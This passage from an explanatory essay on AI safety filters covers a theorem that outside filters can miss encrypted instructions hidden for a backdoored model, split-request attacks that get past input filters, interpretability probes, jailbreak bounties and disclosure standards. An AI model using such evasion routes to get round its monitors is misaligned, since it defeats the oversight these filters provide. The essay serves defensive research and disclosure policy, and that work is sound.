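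Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't look for encrypted orders in a user's choice of words, so the theorem is weak evidence of how often today's filters fail. The theorem matters most to someone who puts a filter around a model they don't trust, because its developer could have trained it to look for such orders. In defence of contrived examples, they mention a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed theoretical until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016.

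A milder form of this imbalance already occurs. The attacks that split a request into pieces worked because the input filter failed to recognise the split request, but the chatbot could reassemble it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the inside of the model. Anthropic's probe has this access, so the theorem about weaker outside filters doesn't directly apply to it. If a model decrypted a hidden instruction, the probe might detect the result in the model's activations. Companies that rent a model cannot add such a probe themselves.

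The team also argues that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because a developer could use the filter's model instead. This seems to overlook that a developer could train two copies of the same model, one to answer and one to check, and accept the doubled cost for the most dangerous subjects.

### Secrecy, bounties and disclosure

Secrecy is a useful additional layer if attackers have to use up resources to learn what is hidden. A person who doesn't know a filter's threshold or training examples has to find its gaps through queries, which use up accounts and leave traces. Sharma and colleagues published their rules and general method but held back some details to protect the system. Withholding such details is compatible with the case for documented filters, since operators mainly need to know what a filter covers and how often it errs. As with Apple's second hash, the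 secret parts should be easy to replace.

Bounties give people who find weaknesses a reason to report them. After its public demonstration, Anthropic paid $55,000 to four participants and nothing to the rest, which works out at about $15 for each hour that all participants spent. That is cheap testing for the company, but someone who could sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty might not report it.

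Anthropic (2025) ran a further programme by invitation only so it could respond to reports quickly, then had the participants test the classifiers used with Claude Opus 4. It also accepted reports from outside the programme of universal jailbreaks concerning biological and other weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks.

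Developers then have to decide which reports are urgent. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began working on a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) reported that the standard would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. A narrow jailbreak that takes experts weeks to find would call for a different response from one that anybody could copy from a forum.

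In *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explore how to adapt the disclosure of software flaws to AI safeguards. The comparison has limits, because one patch can often fix a reported software flaw, whereas a classifier retrained on one jailbreak may still miss a reworded version. A report is therefore more useful if it explains the strategy behind a jailbreak as well as the prompt.

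AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need a quick and safe way to report any jailbreak, and that policymakers and users should also be told about it. One of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. While working on a repair, a developer can warn the businesses that depend on a filter about the weakness without publishing the prompt.
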